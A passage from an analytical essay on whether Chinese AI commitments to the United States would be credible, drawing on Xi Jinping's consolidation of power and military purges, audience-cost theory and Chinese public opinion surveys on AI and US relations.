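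After Mao, party leaders developed habits that limited any one man's power. *China in Xi's "New Era"*, published before Xi's second term ended in 2022, described the regular, peaceful handover of power as the most important of these and argued that Xi was taking China back to personalist dictatorship. In 2018 the legislature abolished the two-term limit on the presidency. Xi's more powerful post, general secretary of the party, had never had a formal term limit, so the change mattered mainly as a sign that he meant to stay.

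According to *Changes of Factional Dynamics under Xi Jinping*, by the political scientist Guoguang Wu, nine of the Politburo's 25 members in 2012 had ties to Hu or to the Communist Youth League, Hu's power base, and eight had ties to Jiang. By 2022, when Xi began a third term as party leader, Wu writes, leaders with networks independent of Xi had virtually disappeared. Premier Li Qiang has followers of his own, but he owes his position to Xi.

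Xi then turned on many of the people he had promoted. By April 2026 the party had punished or begun investigating 47 of the full and alternate members of the Central Committee chosen in 2022, or 12.5 percent. At the same point after the 2017 congress, the share was 0.8 percent.

The purge went furthest in the armed forces. In August the authorities removed Zhang Youxia, the second-in-command, and Liu Zhenli from the Central Military Commission. That left Xi and one other active member on a body that started with seven, according to AsiaOne's *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body* (2026). Ruberry (2026) reported in *Xi purges top generals for 'disloyalty'* that the official allegations included disloyalty as well as corruption. Zhang Shengmin, the general who led the purges, has since joined the Politburo, Wright (2026) notes in *China's Military Purges Accelerate*.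 Unlike Khrushchev, Xi seems to have people who would warn him of a plot.

The Central Committee would be the natural place to organize a challenge to the leadership. When it met in October 2026, 162 full members attended, compared with the 205 elected at the 2022 party congress. People's Daily Online's *Communique of the Fifth Plenary Session of the 20th Central Committee* (2026) records unanimous praise for the leadership "with Comrade Xi Jinping at its core", though members who disagreed would have been very unlikely to say so. Loo's *China's Communist Party pledges tighter discipline ahead of 2027 congress* (2026) reports that the meeting also confirmed 33 expulsions and set the next party congress for the second half of 2027, when observers widely expect Xi to seek a fourth term.

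Officials who wanted to act against Xi would have trouble trusting one another. Guoguang Wu argues that members of rival groups below Xi gather evidence of each other's corruption and take it to him. In the earlier example, the minister who risked prison had to be more than 83 percent sure of success. A plot that needed two other people, each 90 percent likely to join and keep quiet, would have only an 81 percent chance of success, which is below his threshold.

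Some scholars have disputed the personalist label, arguing that Xi preserved collective leadership by balancing factions. Good Authority's *Did Xi Jinping just become China's strongman* answered "not quite". Both arguments were easier to make before 2022, while Hu Jintao's associates still held senior posts.

The purges have also led some people to doubt Xi's strength. Shanaz (2026) describes a worldwide debate about his control of the party and the army, which had seemed unassailable before recent events. A leader who trusted his generals would not need to remove so many of them. But the generals did not stop him, and The Straits Times' *China's purges of top military commanders spur questions about war-waging ability* (2026) concludes that removing them strengthened his control, although it left key posts vacant.

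Guoguang Wu's explanation fits both observations. Wu argues that Zhang Youxia became dangerous to Xi once the fall of two rival generals, He Weidong and Miao Hua, left nobody below Xi to balance Zhang. On this view, Xi is in charge but must keep watching for anyone who might become strong enough to threaten him. Wu expects the competition below Xi to produce a new oligarchy eventually, so a classification of the regime that is right in 2026 may not last.

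The evidence now favours calling Xi a boss. Some of his colleagues may well be able to frighten him, but audience costs require that they can punish him for breaking a particular promise and that Washington knows they can.

### How the classification changes the prediction

| View of Xi's rule | Who could punish him | What it implies for an AI pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained party leader | Other senior party figures | He could suffer for breaking it, or for keeping it, depending on what they want |
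| Boss | Hardly anyone | He could keep or break it with little penalty from elites |
| Powerful but at risk of a coup | Officers or officials whom outsiders can't identify | He might suffer either way, but Washington could not estimate how much |

Weeks's estimates for single-party and personalist regimes imply that an American official who saw a 75 percent chance that Xi's rule was personalist would expect targets to resist about 43 percent of Chinese threats. The official could not apply that number to a promise about AI, but if Chinese elites would want Xi to keep the promise, a higher chance of personalist rule should likewise make it less credible.

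It isn't clear that other Chinese leaders would punish Xi for breaking a pledge on AI. Civilian officials might value a stable relationship with Washington, while generals might resent any limit on their weapons. Guoguang Wu thinks one-man rule leaves little room for policy disagreements among Xi's subordinates, and that foreign observers exaggerate them. If he is right, there may be no group in the leadership that would care about an AI pledge whatever Xi thinks of it.

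A boss also has an advantage over a constrained leader. Xi could keep an AI agreement even if most of the Politburo considered it a humiliation, whereas a constrained general secretary might have to abandon it. The freedom that makes a boss's threats less believable in Weeks's theory also makes him better able to keep an unpopular promise of restraint if he wants to.

Washington would struggle to observe disagreement among Chinese leaders over an AI pledge. The party forbids dissent once it has made a decision, and The Diplomat (2025) warned that outsiders can't take even leaks from the top at face value. Evidence of a Politburo dispute over a 2026 pledge may emerge years later, too late to help American officials decide whether to rely on it.

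### Which way nationalist opinion pushes

In Li and Chen's peacekeeping experiment, Chinese citizens minded a broken promise, but that promise was to help the United Nations. Many Chinese people might see a secret AI project that broke a promise to the United States as a refusal to let a rival hold China back.

Researchers at Tsinghua University surveyed 2,000 people online in July and September 2025 for the Center for International Security and Strategy's *Chinese Outlook on International Security* (2025). About 79 percent thought Washington wanted to contain China's development. Eighty-five percent supported retaliating against American tariffs, most often to protect "national dignity". The Carter Center's *Chinese Public Expects to be Treated as Equals in Trade* similarly describes a public ready to make sacrifices for a balanced deal.

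Chinese commentators have described the AI talks in the same way. A Global Times commentary quoted in Asia Times said Washington was trying to hold on to "its window of advantage" for as long as possible. The columnist Chen Xia said the Americans wanted global AI rules that would keep other countries permanently behind. A reader who believed this would have little reason to be angry if Beijing ignored those rules.

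Suppose a pledge to limit AI training lowers the Chinese government's approval by 10 points for as long as the government appears to be giving in to Washington. If it broke the pledge, it would win back those 10 points and lose 7 for breaking its word, a net gain of 3. If people did not see the pledge as a concession, the same 7-point loss could help deter the government from breaking it.

The Chinese government has some influence over how people see a pledge. The Tsinghua researchers asked respondents to rate the United States out of 100, after giving some of them news reports about China–US trade. The average rating was about 41 among people who read nothing, 48 after positive reports and 35 after negative ones. If state media can change opinion of the United States as a whole this easily, they can probably make an AI agreement look like either cooperation between equals or a surrender.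 But the effect may fade within days, and the government might find it harder to calm people who were already angry.

### What Chinese people think about AI

Chinese people want their government to regulate AI, but it is less clear that they want it to do so with other countries. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of seven countries, including 2,036 people in China. Chinese respondents were among the most likely to agree that AI requires regulation. Respondents then chose between pairs of hypothetical proposals that differed in their aims, who wrote the rules, and whether the rules were national or international. People in five of the seven countries preferred international rules, Americans had no clear preference, and Chinese respondents preferred national rules. Chinese respondents also leaned slightly towards safety over innovation,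 but the difference could have been due to chance.

Other dangers worry Chinese people more than AI does. In the Tsinghua survey, about 30 percent of respondents rated uncontrolled general or super AI as a high or very high threat to China, and 34 percent gave that rating to the use of AI in nuclear, chemical and biological fields. For strategic competition with the United States, the figure was 60 percent.

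Public opinion is more favourable to keeping people in charge of weapons. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, asked 1,000 people in each of nine countries, including China, about six military uses of AI. In every country, respondents gave the least support to a system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention. Removing people from such decisions would therefore be relatively unpopular in China, whether or not the government had pledged to keep them involved.

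Fear of AI does not necessarily make people want restraint, though. Across the nine countries, Jungherr and colleagues found that people who saw more risks in AI were slightly more likely to support its military use. They suggest that some people may see military use as a strategic necessity. If Chinese people reason this way, news of an American breakthrough could make them more afraid of AI and less willing to limit China's own AI.

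Some Chinese people also support working with the United States. The Carter Center's *Threat and Opportunity* reports a survey of 2,506 Chinese adults between October 2025 and January 2026. Seventy-three percent considered the United States a threat to China's security, yet 68 percent thought the two countries had common interests in technological innovation. In *Chinese Public Wants a Balanced Approach to the United States*, Kafura, Smeltz and colleagues found in 2025 that only 17 percent regarded the United States as a friend, but a majority wanted Beijing to mix cooperation with containment.

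In the Jamestown Foundation's *How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI*, 61 percent of students at elite universities thought AI would not be developed safely unless China and the United States cooperated. Some of these students may later advise the government. But 43 percent opposed a six-month worldwide pause on large AI systems and only 35 percent supported one, so they seem to have wanted cooperation without a pause.

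Nobody in these surveys was asked to judge a government that broke an AI pledge to Washington. Most of the samples came from online panels, and some respondents may have hesitated to disagree with official policy. The results are more useful for predicting which pledges would look like concessions than for estimating the penalty for breaking one.

### A leader who expects to stay

Xi could keep a promise longer than any American president could. He has led China since 2012 and will probably still lead it after Trump leaves office in January 2029. A fourth term would normally run until 2032, when he will be 79.

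In McGillivray and Smith's theory, foreigners punish the leader rather than his country, so a long tenure might make a leader's pledge more credible. If Xi faced the same choice as the president in the earlier example, he would gain 30 by breaking a pledge and lose 10 in every year he had left in office. With six years left he would lose 60, so he should keep his word.

The calculation depends on future presidents continuing to punish Xi. If he expects Trump's successor to offer him a new start in 2029, he would lose only about 20, and breaking the pledge would be worthwhile. A long tenure also gives a leader more time to benefit from cheating. If a secret AI project were worth 12 a year to Xi, he would gain more than he lost however long he stayed in office.

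Xi's own record shows that continuity in leadership doesn't guarantee that a promise will be kept. He told Barack Obama in 2015 that China did not intend to militarize the Spratly Islands, but China later put missiles there while he was still in charge. Such a record can make later promises less believable, as the reminder of China's "peaceful rise" did in Takei's experiment. This would damage Xi's reputation even if nobody in China could punish him.

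The advantage also lasts only as long as Xi holds power. The Jamestown Foundation's *Terminal Authority* describes an emerging succession crisis and traces it partly to the return of personalist rule. The United States at least has scheduled elections, so other governments know when its policy may change. If Xi fell seriously ill, American officials might not know for weeks who was making decisions about AI, let alone whether that person felt bound by Xi's promises.

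### Why a printed pledge means more

When Beijing publishes a pledge in Chinese, the pledge becomes somewhat harder to deny later. Publication also tells thousands of officials and officers, who are expected to follow the published line, what the policy is. An officer later ordered to bypass a human check could point to the text and ask for the order in writing. Washington therefore has more reason to rely on the 2024 nuclear commitment, which China's Foreign Ministry published, than on Bessent's account of the Shenzhen understanding.

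Publishing a pledge creates little audience cost by itself. Censors can stop newspapers from mentioning the pledge, and the party's hold over Chinese AI companies makes it risky for their employees to reveal a breach. American researchers can download and test the open models that Chinese companies release, but these would not include a forbidden military system.

The party may keep some AI pledges because it wants to. It insists on controlling the army, and a weapon that could start a battle without orders would take a decision away from Xi. American officials can give this motive some weight even if they expect no one to punish him for breaking a pledge.

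However, self-interest protects a pledge only as long as the interest lasts, and Xi's may change. Having just purged his generals for disloyalty, he might worry about losing control of autonomous weapons, or he might decide that software is more obedient than officers. The purge also left commands vacant, and a shortage of trusted commanders could give him another reason to automate their work.

### Which pledges Washington could believe

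On this evidence, Washington has most reason to believe a Chinese pledge if Beijing has published it in its own words, it serves the party's wish for control, and Chinese readers would not see it as a concession. The commitment to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons meets these conditions well. A promise that a named officer will approve every strike on a crewed ship could also meet them, if both countries made it at the same time and exchanged records after any incident.

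A promise to report AI accidents is harder to assess. China would have good reason to report an accident that was about to spread to American networks, because Washington would find out anyway and might mistake it for an attack. It would have much less reason to report an accident inside a Chinese laboratory, which no opposition party or newspaper is likely to expose. Washington could therefore trust a promise more if it covered only accidents with effects abroad.

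Promises to limit the training of advanced models, or to stop copying the abilities of American ones, are less believable. Chinese companies would lose a great deal by complying, inspectors would struggle to verify compliance, and state media have already taught readers to see such demands as attempts to contain China. A promise meant to bind Xi's successor would be even less believable.

If Trump persuaded Xi at the Miami summit to publish a Chinese version of the Shenzhen sentence about military decisions, Washington would at least know what Xi had promised, though it would still have to watch what his forces did.
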